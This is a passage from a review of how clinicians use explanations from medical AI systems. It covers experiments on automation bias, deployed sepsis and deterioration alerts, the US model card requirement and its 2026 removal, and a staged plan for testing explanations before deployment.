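The same research group ran such a test in a simulated intensive care ward, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The 38 doctors had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis and saw AI recommendations that the researchers had invented. The recommendation was safe for four patients and dangerous for the other two, such as a large increase in vasopressor for someone whose blood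 pressure was already high.

The screen also showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, according to the AI
- how the dose would change the patient's predicted risk of death
- the five variables that contributed most
- the three past cases in the training data that had influenced the recommendation most

The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, but the 29% for safe ones does not. For half the unsafe recommendations, the nurse then used scripted comments to try to change the doctor's mind, which worked only 5% of the time.

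These doctors resisted bad advice much better than the participants in most other experiments. But the unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

Eye tracking gives some indirect evidence of whether doctors use explanations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one place, for the 19 doctors whose eye movements were successfully recorded. Doctors made an average of 704 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe, 37% more. For the explanations, the averages were 75 when the advice was safe and 94 when it was unsafe,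 and the difference was not significant.

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect doctors from unsafe advice. This may well be true, but the evidence is limited. Fixations on the explanations rose by about 25% when the advice was unsafe, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference. Festor and colleagues report that the doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice, probably because they recognised a dangerous dose from the number alone and did not need to investigate. An explanation might matter more for a moderately wrong dose, which the experiment did not include.

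### Translating SHAP into clinical terms

The results may be weak because a list of variables leaves doctors to work out what it means for the patient. Hur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (*npj Digital Medicine*). Sixty-three surgeons and physicians decided how much blood to order for patients before surgery, saw the system's advice, and could then revise their decision. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation.

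If a chart shows a large bar for haemoglobin, the written explanation might add that the patient is already anaemic and is about to have an operation that often causes heavy bleeding. The model and its output would be the same, but the surgeon would no longer have to work out how the bar relates to the decision about blood.

When clinicians saw only the system's result, they moved about half of the way from their first estimate to the system's. They moved about 60% of the way when they also saw the SHAP chart, and a little over 70% when they saw both the chart and the clinical explanation. Their ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability also rose with each addition.

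This is good evidence that clinicians want something that a technically sound SHAP chart leaves out. The text may have made the explanation more relevant to the decision, or helped clinicians who had trouble reading the chart, as several of Haas and colleagues' participants did at first. People may also be more easily persuaded by longer advice. A placebo text like the one Jacobs and colleagues used would help distinguish these possibilities.

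Greater acceptance of advice doesn't mean better decisions. As with the sonographer's estimates of fetal age, moving further towards the system's figure can reduce the error or increase it. Hur and colleagues compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which measures whether clinicians ordered the right amount of blood. To show that clinical explanations improve decisions, an experiment would have to include wrong advice with equally well-written explanations. These could be especially misleading if they gave a medical reason that the model didn't use in its calculation.

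AICare, a newer system, combines several kinds of help that clinicians have asked for. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested it with 16 clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. AICare plots changes in a patient's risk between visits and lists the factors behind it. Clinicians can click on a factor to see its trend or compare the patient with others. A language model then turns the findings into a short written recommendation.

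The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses when they used AICare, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Reducing mental effort is valuable in itself, but the added confidence could be a problem, because a doctor who is surer of a wrong diagnosis may be slower to reconsider it. The study tested all the features together, so it can't show which of them reduced effort or raised confidence.

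Senior clinicians explored the data more actively than junior ones, mostly to challenge the AI's reasoning, and tended to take slightly longer. Junior clinicians clicked less and used the system to structure their own analysis. Zhu and colleagues present these as two legitimate ways of working that a design should support. However, if the pattern holds beyond 16 people, the least experienced clinicians would also check the AI least.

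### When the explanation is easy to read

A doctor doesn't need to know what a SHAP value is to follow a language model's written argument that a patient's rash and joint pain suggest a particular disease. The main danger of such explanations is that they persuade her when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people defer more to AI, but the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. Most trials compare correct advice with incorrect advice and give reasons for both.

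One such trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three patients. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

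The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the harm from each error, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the patients with sound recommendations, the adjusted gap on the other three would be about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have with no advice. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect doctors from its errors.

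*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 111 medical students that included a group without explanations. Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students who read misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they could not have relied on their own doubts to spot their mistakes.

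More experienced clinicians may benefit less from AI advice, as well as being harmed less by it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased responses removed much of the benefit, and asking the model for step-by-step reasoning or further analysis did not restore it.

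### Why the format of written reasons matters

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures on how often doctors follow wrong written advice. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 patients, each from a short description and at least one scan.

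| Format | How often the AI was right | Radiologists followed correct advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis listed) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 12.2 percentage points better than those without AI and 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis.

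Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the AI's errors, but the table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They followed correct advice at least as often, and the advice was better, because GPT-4 diagnosed one more patient in 20 correctly when it reasoned step by step.

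The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right, step-by-step reasoning still performed better. When they looked only at patients for whom the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, it had no significant benefit. They note that this second analysis leaves out the patients for whom AI advice made the most difference. It is therefore uncertain whether the reasoning itself helped, apart from the better diagnoses that came with it.

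The result for lists is more striking because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. This is plausible, but the formats also differed in which patients the AI got wrong. Its first choice was wrong for seven patients in the list format and four with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the additional errors may have been easy for radiologists to make themselves.

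Poor explanations can also be persuasive. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, three dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation, though they agreed only moderately about which ones were poor. When the AI was right, low-quality written reasons raised the public's accuracy by about 12 points more than low-quality heatmaps and about 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar images. Non-experts also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. This may be because a vague reason, such as an irregular border, fits many moles and is hard to contradict.

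### Ratings of usefulness and actual behaviour

Clinicians' ratings did not match their behaviour in several of these experiments, which is a reason to run them even though asking clinicians which explanations help would be much cheaper. Doctors in the 2023 sepsis study rated the explanations low for usefulness, at about 2 out of 5 on average, but those who gave higher ratings did not choose doses closer to the AI's. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. Yet people with more familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

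In the simulated ward, how useful doctors found an explanation was also unrelated to how often they looked at it. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the explanations 3.2 on average and the past cases from the training data lowest, at 1.4. Yet relative to the space each explanation took up on the screen, doctors looked at the past cases more than at the other three. They looked at them 6.1 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 3.3 times for the list of important variables. They may have been trying to understand these cases.

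Some of this mismatch is to be expected, because an explanation that helps a doctor see that the advice is wrong is useful but makes her less likely to follow it. Ratings of usefulness could therefore be accurate and still not correlate with adherence. The doctors in the sepsis experiments also rated the explanations only once, at the end, so their ratings can't show which explanations helped with which patients.

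It is more worrying when people can't tell good influence from bad. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also found the three formats about equally helpful, although those who saw the list followed wrong advice at least twice as often as the others.

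### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

Clinicians may be able to use an AI better even if they don't understand its reasons. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had performed on similar past cases, but not when they knew its overall accuracy, the figure developers usually provide. Seeing its performance on similar cases helped most when the AI was confident but wrong.

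The participants did not report understanding the system any better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on an AI by seeing how it performs, not from explanations. This fits the other experiments, in which giving clinicians a reason for a score rarely helped them judge whether the score was right. But reported understanding is a weak measure, and the participants may have learned more than they realised. Gurney and colleagues apply the results to physicians, but the paper's summary of the study does not identify the participants as clinicians, so the finding still needs to be tested with doctors and nurses.

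A record of an AI's past performance resembles an example-based explanation because both use earlier patients, but only the record shows whether the AI was right about them. This is closer to what the clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted to know, which was whether a model would work for their own patient.

The method depends on how developers define a similar case. If they compared patients using only CORONET's own variables, a patient with a cancer emergency might be matched with people who had mild COVID-19 and went home safely. The record would then look reassuring for the same reason the score did. The comparison could warn the doctor only if it included a variable the model doesn't use, such as recent chemotherapy.

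## What happens to explanations and model documentation in hospitals

On a ward, clinicians may have to click to see an explanation, and nobody notices if they never do. Studies of live systems can therefore show whether clinicians look at explanations when they don't have to.

### A warning score built from nurses' records

The CONCERN system predicts whether a hospital patient's condition will get worse. It models how nurses keep records, because nurses document differently when they are worried about a patient. Two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group in the United States introduced it in 2020. Each patient on a clinician's list has a green, yellow or red circle, and clicking on it opens an explanation. The explanation lists five categories of evidence, such as what nurses wrote in their notes and how often they recorded vital signs. It also shows how much each category counted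 for this patient, the records behind each category, and how the prediction has changed during the stay.

*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight nurses, eight doctors and a physician assistant who had worked with CONCERN for one to six months. The researchers also accepted clinicians who did not use CONCERN routinely, because a sample of enthusiasts would have biased the results.

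Some of the clinicians wanted to know what a colour was based on before they trusted it. Others did not want detail, because the score was only one of many things they considered. One doctor called the score an extra data point that gave them a reason to double-check their own assessment, and felt they already knew enough about how it worked.

That attitude makes sense if a warning only leads to a second look. Several clinicians said they would check the patient's chart if they saw a yellow or red circle, and one would then visit the patient. Another doctor recalled a patient whose circle had turned yellow only because staff were documenting a lot for unrelated reasons, and was still glad of the prompt. A second look takes little effort and gives the doctor more information than the explanation would.

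An explanation matters more when the score might falsely reassure clinicians or replace their own knowledge of the patient. One nurse said her trust would suffer if she was worried about a patient and the system showed a green circle. Many clinicians expected to rely on such systems more at night, when they look after more patients and know them less well. But they also have the least time to open an explanation then.

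Some comments suggest that clinicians had not opened the explanation or taken it in. One nurse did not know whether the score used vital signs or laboratory results. A doctor thought there was a way to see what had gone into a score, but did not sound sure. Another asked what "vital sign frequency", one of the five categories, meant. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the hospitals launched CONCERN during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had little chance to train staff in person, so better training might have prevented some of this confusion.

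Many clinicians wanted to see the one value that had changed a patient's rating to yellow or red. The model combines many signals, so often no single value is responsible, and a display that named one would misrepresent the model. The clinicians mostly judged CONCERN's accuracy by whether it matched their own impression of the patient. None of them asked for a certainty score, but when the interviewer suggested one, they said it would help. The Toronto clinicians had wanted such a score when they imagined similar alerts.

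The interviews also found that some nurses had changed how they documented, or said they would, to make the score match their own view of the patient. One had tried to enter information she thought CONCERN used, and when the score did not change, she wondered whether she was putting it in the wrong boxes. An experiment with fixed cases cannot detect this effect. Once nurses know what a model uses, they can alter the data it receives. This might get a worried nurse help sooner, but the model was trained on records from nurses who were not trying to influence it, so its predictions may become less accurate.

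Knowing a model's inputs can also help clinicians find its weaknesses. One nurse doubted that how often nurses wrote notes could predict anything, because she wrote a note at the end of every shift whether or not something had happened. Developers could check her objection against the data. A few nurses reading the explanation carefully would be enough to find such weaknesses.

These interviews were about a live system, but the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, 14 of the 17 participants worked at one hospital, and none worked in intensive care.

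### How other systems won trust

Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system at Duke University Hospital, relied on people for much of what developers expect from an explanation. Nurses on a rapid response team monitored the risk scores and phoned doctors in the emergency department about patients at high risk, so a doctor who doubted a warning could discuss it with the nurse. In *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (2020), Sendak, Elish and colleagues, who developed and evaluated the system, put less weight on making the model interpretable than on defining the problem with staff, building relationships, respecting doctors' discretion and collecting feedback.

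Their account shows that a hospital can introduce an opaque model without first explaining to every doctor how it works. The team did not compare the system with a version that included explanations, so the account doesn't show whether explanations would have helped. The arrangement also takes up nurses' time.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, from interviews with clinicians who used TREWS, a sepsis warning system. The clinicians saw themselves as working in partnership with the system, and could come to trust it without a deep understanding of machine learning. Their own experience with it, endorsement by experts and a design that left decisions to them all contributed to this trust. Similarly, one doctor who used CONCERN wanted a published study of the score's effects, and another said that a colleague's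 story about catching a deteriorating patient early would carry a lot of weight. Such a story is poor evidence of accuracy, because colleagues are less likely to talk about false alarms.

Radiologists may need reasons more, because an AI result can directly contradict what they see in an image. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three groups of radiologists at a large US hospital who used AI tools for different diagnoses. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' own judgements and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only one group regularly used the AI results in its final judgements. Radiologists in that group put effort into questioning the results and relating them to their own findings, while the other two groups did not.

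The tools and the diagnoses differed between the groups, so the study can't show why one group engaged with its tool. It suggests that putting AI into a hospital does not ensure that anyone uses it, and that using an opaque tool well takes extra work. An explanation might reduce that work if it gave radiologists something to check.

### What usage logs can show

Counting how often clinicians open explanations would give the most direct evidence of whether they use them. Clinicians have to click to see CONCERN's explanation, so a hospital could log every opening, but the study by Schwartz and colleagues relied on interviews.

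Researchers more often report how clinicians respond to alerts. In a second 2022 paper on TREWS, Henry and colleagues analysed how staff at five hospitals interacted with the system over two years. Providers evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. This is unusually strong evidence that clinicians paid attention to a prediction system. But a provider can evaluate an alert by examining the patient or reading the chart, so the 89% does not measure how often providers read the system's reasons.

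Even an exact count of how often explanations are opened would be hard to interpret. Clinicians in several interview studies said that they would open an explanation when they disagreed with the system. If they do exactly that and disagree with one alert in ten, the log will show a rate of 10%. The same rate could also come from a few curious people who click on everything. To distinguish these cases, the log would have to record who opened the explanation, whether they had already decided, and what they did next.

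### A federal requirement for model cards

Model documentation has been tried on a much larger scale than explanations because of the US model card requirement. ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, added this requirement to its certification criteria in 2024 through a rule known as HTI-1. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all nonfederal general hospitals use certified software.

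| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | ONC proposes the requirement |
| January 2024 | ONC finalises it in HTI-1 |
| January 2025 | Certified software with predictive tools must offer the information |
| April 2025 | An association of software developers asks for changes to certification |
| December 2025 | ONC proposes removing the requirement, in a rule known as HTI-5 |
| February 2026 | Public comments close |
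| October 2026 | ONC finalises HTI-5 |
| 28 December 2026 | The removal takes effect |

HTI-1 called the 31 required items "source attributes". They fell into nine categories, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*. The categories included the tool's purpose, uses the developer warned against, the data behind the tool, fairness checks, tests on outside data, and an update schedule. Developers had to let users see and change the attributes, and had to assess and reduce the risks of their predictive tools.

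ONC expected hospitals to choose more accurate tools once they could compare them. It estimated that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would more often use models that detect more cases.

### The agency's case for removing it

In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, gave its reasons for dropping the requirement. Some were political. President Trump had revoked two executive orders that HTI-1 cited, and a new order directed agencies to reconsider rules that might hold back American AI. But ONC also made factual claims about how people used the documentation.

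ONC first claimed that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. It cited a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that develop electronic health record software. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a single attribute. It also had no such evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test an algorithm on local patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and professionals would value the information.

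The claim about clinicians is plausible, because clinicians who have no time to open an explanation of one patient's score are unlikely to read 31 items about the model. In the Dutch study by Mingels and colleagues, clinicians who had time to read a model card still liked it least of three documents.

The lack of public evidence is much weaker support. Hospitals have little reason to publish that an administrator opened a web page, so there would be little such evidence even if administrators did this every day. Record software can count clicks, and ASTP/ONC used counts of this kind elsewhere in the same document. For example, it reported that customers of Epic, which makes record software, had used one feature to reconcile 66 million medication entries in 2024. It gave no comparable figure for source attributes. The companies that told the agency that clinicians did not engage with source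 attributes also had to pay to provide them.

ONC also proposed dropping the requirement for that medication feature, but for the opposite reason. The feature was so widely used that developers would probably keep it anyway. The two arguments are compatible, since one is that a mandate is unnecessary and the other is that the information has little value. But the second argument requires evidence that the information goes unused, and ONC had data only for the first.

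It next claimed that the expected savings were not being realised, again citing the absence of supporting research. The requirement had applied for just under a year. For research to show savings by then, a hospital would have had to compare sepsis tools, replace the one it had, and measure the results, and researchers would have had to publish them. The lack of published savings after one year is therefore weak evidence against an estimate covering ten years.

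ONC also repeated the developers' complaint that certified software faced rules that other health AI companies did not, and said that the burden discouraged innovation. These arguments about fairness and cost could justify removing even a useful document if it cost too much. ONC estimated that the final rule would save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all of HTI-5, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

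### The objections and the agency's answers

The American Medical Informatics Association, whose members include clinicians and researchers who work with health data, called removing the documentation requirement premature in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026). Developers had already paid to build the documentation, so most of the remaining cost was maintenance. The association asked what literature review or monitoring supported the statement that no evidence existed. It argued that without an evaluation, nobody could tell whether the requirement had failed or its effects had not been measured properly.

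It also said that its physician members might not always read how a model was trained, but would trust its advice less if they could not. Documentation that nobody reads could therefore have some value, because people may feel safer knowing that somebody could check it, but this reassurance is justified only if somebody does. The association also cited an American Medical Association survey in which 72% of physicians considered validation data useful. Like other surveys, it shows what physicians say they want.

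California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered each of the agency's reasons in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). His office had begun asking hospitals in 2022 how they dealt with racial bias in the decision tools they bought. Many said they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally could not see how the models worked because sellers treated the details as trade secrets. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

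Bonta argued that ONC should improve model cards if providers found them hard to use, and that removing them would move the burden from developers to hospitals. A federal anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use variables such as race, sex or age, and a hospital can't easily do this if the developer won't say which variables its model uses.

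Bonta's findings show that hospitals lacked information, but they don't show that model cards solved the problem, because the inquiry began before the requirement existed. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. Members of a group that promotes model cards are likely to give that answer, and the question did not measure whether they read the cards.

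Others wanted to replace the requirement rather than remove it. The American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could undermine clinicians' trust and raise liability costs. ACP (2026) recommended basing oversight on a tool's risk if the existing rules needed refining. This could have addressed part of the developers' complaint, since a tool that predicts missed appointments might need less documentation than a sepsis alert.

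ONC dropped much of what it had proposed in HTI-5 but kept its proposal to remove the model card requirement. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed 14 and revised seven. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on the model card proposal opposed it. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but answered that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the rule against discrimination.

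The FDA does not review many of the predictive tools in health record software, so for those tools only the discrimination rule remains. That rule puts duties on the hospital, but a hospital could comply without knowing how often its sepsis alert is wrong.

ONC had cited a letter from the EHR Association. The association (2026) said it was still studying the final rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

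### Useless documents or the wrong readers

The dispute depends largely on whom the documentation was for. Some hold that developers should not have to produce a document that clinicians don't open, because it is useless. Others hold that clinicians were never its main readers. AMIA wrote that this kind of transparency generally helps a health system's AI governance staff evaluate a tool, after which they can advise clinicians on how to use it. Michael Craige, a company founder, argued in The Regulatory Review that the attributes were for procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who needed a standard way to compare and audit products.

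ONC's proposal gave these readers some attention. It mentioned administrators and reported finding no research showing that the requirement had improved how health care organisations evaluate AI. But its only positive evidence that model cards go unused was the developers' letter, which was about clinicians during care. Both readings predict that clinicians will rarely open a model card, so the letter doesn't help us choose between them.

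An explanation of the sepsis score for the woman who had bowel surgery can help her only if someone reads it while deciding on her care, but a model card can protect her even if her doctor has never heard of it. Suppose five members of a hospital committee read the card before buying the sepsis alert. They notice that the developer tested the alert on hardly anyone over 75, so they first have it tested on the hospital's own older patients. A usage log would record only five openings of the card, although the committee's decision might affect thousands of patients.

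A model card can also reveal a problem that is hard to see in explanations of individual outputs. Bonta's letter describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It treated high past spending as a sign of medical need, and because Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, it underestimated how ill they were. SHAP charts could have shown faithfully which variables raised each patient's predicted cost, and all of them might have looked reasonable. If a model card had stated that the algorithm predicted cost, a buyer could have asked whether cost was the right target.

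Documentation also gives a hospital something to compare with its own results. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The developer's figures alone would have misled a buyer, but the hospital needed them to see how far the model fell short.

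These examples show how documentation could help hospital buyers, but not how often it did under HTI-1. Bonta and AMIA described a demand for model cards, but neither named a hospital that had rejected or corrected a tool because of a source attribute. AMIA wrote that there was too little evidence to judge how well the requirement worked. The second reading therefore explains what model cards are for more convincingly than it shows that they worked. ONC could have tested whether they worked by asking a sample of hospital committees which attributes they had read and whether any had changed a purchase.

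After 28 December 2026, hospitals will have to ask for this information in their own contracts, and no federal rule will require developers of certified software to keep monitoring a predictive tool after they sell it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record the outputs their staff overrule, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether treatment is paid for. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinical review, so human reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not.

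Large hospitals may have the staff to negotiate such contracts and keep such records, but smaller ones will find it harder. AMIA also warned that developers could start charging extra for features that certification used to guarantee.

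## A sequence of tests before deployment

A developer who wants to add an explanation to a sepsis alert can test the explanation on a computer overnight or in an experiment with hundreds of clinicians. Running the computer test first makes sense because there is little point in asking clinicians to judge an explanation that misrepresents the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted such tests into three levels.

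| Level | Who takes part | Example for a sepsis alert | When it is most suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Change the lactate value and check that the score moves as the chart implies | After people have already tested that kind of explanation, or while a method is immature |
| Human-grounded | People without medical training, on a simplified task | Read a chart and predict how the score would change | To compare general qualities, such as which format people understand best in a hurry |
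| Application-grounded | Clinicians, on the real task or part of it | Decide whether to treat a patient | When the developer has a definite use in mind |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the last level the best way to show that a system works, because it tests the system on the task it was built for. The other two levels are substitutes, and they list the question of which substitutes predict success on real tasks as an open problem. A chart that passes a test with the public can still fail with doctors, because medical knowledge makes some misreadings possible. For example, the doctor who took "+12" to mean 12% above normal could make that mistake because she knew that lactate has a normal range.

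Many research teams never test their explanations on people. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 84 of 274 healthcare papers for having no evaluation with users, even though an earlier round of screening had looked for papers with one.

### Five stages for a sepsis alert

A full programme also needs a stage before these tests to decide what the explanation is for, and a stage after them to see whether anyone on a ward uses it. The stopping rules in the table are suggestions. Developers should set their own before seeing any results, because almost any result can look good enough if the rules are set afterwards.

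| Stage | Failure it detects | Result that should stop or change the project | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision | The explanation is irrelevant | Clinicians can't name a decision it would change | Whether the explanation is faithful or readable |
| 2. Test faithfulness | The explanation misrepresents the model, or the model relies on a shortcut | Variables low on the chart affect the score more than those at the top | Whether clinicians understand it |
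| 3. Think-aloud sessions | Clinicians misread it | Two of ten make the same mistake, and it could affect treatment | How common the mistake is, and whether decisions improve |
| 4. Controlled comparison | It persuades clinicians without informing them | They follow wrong advice more often with it, or do no better than with an empty explanation | Behaviour on a busy ward |
| 5. Silent run and pilot | The alert comes too late, or nobody opens the explanation | Clinicians rarely open it even when they overrule the alert | Rare harms and effects on patients' survival |

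**Stating the decision** takes a few meetings. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, write that developers should connect a model's output to a defined user, a decision, an action and a measurable outcome. For the sepsis alert, the statement might be "The nurse in charge uses the chart to decide whether to call the emergency team now or repeat the blood test first." The outcome could be the number of calls for patients who turn out not to have sepsis and any delays for patients who do.

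The developer can then try the idea on paper by taking 20 past alerts, writing down what the explanation would have shown for each, and asking a few clinicians whether it would have changed what they did. If they almost always say no, the money would be better spent on something else, such as a display of trends or more validation.

For this stage, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) suggests that clinicians rate each explanation on four-point scales for relevance, coherence and actionability. It advises against combining the ratings into one score, because an explanation can be very relevant and still give a clinician nothing to act on.

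They also recommend that clinicians' screens show only variables that are highly relevant and actionable. Length of stay, for example, can raise a patient's risk score, but nobody can act on it. Many of the clinicians in the interview studies would like this, but leaving variables out can make a chart less faithful. For the woman with suspected sepsis, age added 5 points to her score. Without that bar, the rest would add up to 26%, although her score was 31%. A single bar labelled "other factors" would keep the chart short and the sum correct.

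**Testing faithfulness** needs past patients' data but no clinicians. Lago and colleagues describe several tests that would suit a sepsis alert. In a deletion test, the developer removes or alters one variable at a time and checks whether the variables at the top of the chart change the score most. In a white box check, the developer applies the explanation method to a simple model whose workings are already known, such as a decision tree, and checks whether the explanations match how the model works.

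A developer could also train a copy of the sepsis model that relies heavily on orders for blood cultures. If the copy's chart doesn't rank those orders near the top, clinicians can't count on the chart to reveal a similar shortcut in the real model.

One test is not enough, because an explanation method can pass one test and fail another. Lago and colleagues compared two heatmap methods by blanking out the area that each had marked as most important. The model's accuracy fell for one method but not for the other, so the second method had marked an area that the model did not need. Both methods seemed faithful when the researchers randomised the model's layers and looked only at its accuracy.

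They suggest first checking that an explanation matches medical knowledge, and testing its fidelity only if it does. That order could discard the most useful explanations a developer sees. A chart showing that the score depends on orders for blood cultures looks medically odd, but it may be accurately showing a fault in the model. It seems safer to test fidelity first, then treat an odd but faithful explanation as a reason to repair the model.

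CLIX-M also recommends comparing the main variables behind correct predictions with those behind incorrect ones. This check could save the cost of a large experiment. If charts for false alarms look just like charts for real sepsis, a clinician can't tell the two apart from the chart alone. She would need information that the model lacks, such as that the patient had a seizure an hour ago. The developer would then know to check in the next stages whether the chart prompts clinicians to use such information.

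**Think-aloud sessions** come next, with perhaps ten clinicians. If both nurses and doctors will receive the alert, both should take part, and some of the alerts should be wrong. Redesigning when at least two of the ten make the same mistake gives about an 85% chance of catching a mistake that 30% of clinicians make, but only about a 26% chance of catching one that 10% make. If the mistake could kill a patient, one clinician making it is enough to justify a redesign.

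The developer then revises the explanation and tests it on ten new people, since the first ten have already learned to read it. If clinicians still misread the third version, the format is probably wrong, and the developer should try a different one or leave the explanation out.

### Designing the controlled comparison

The fourth stage tests whether the explanation improves decisions. The developer randomly assigns clinicians to four groups, or arms, which all assess the same kinds of patients.

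| Arm | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No AI | How often clinicians make the same mistakes unaided |
| AI alone | The effect of the advice |
| AI with explanation | What the explanation adds to the advice |
| AI with empty explanation | Whether any text or chart would have done the same |

The empty explanation should look as much like the real one as possible. For a SHAP chart, it could be a panel of the same size that lists the variables the model received but not how much each one mattered. Jacobs and colleagues used an uninformative sentence as the empty explanation in their antidepressant study. If clinicians do equally well with the real and empty versions, they are probably not using the information in the chart.

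Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations that people write. An experienced intensive care doctor could add a line to each case about why the patient might or might not have sepsis. If even those notes don't help colleagues reject wrong advice, a better chart probably won't either. This comparison could be a small fifth arm or part of an earlier pilot.

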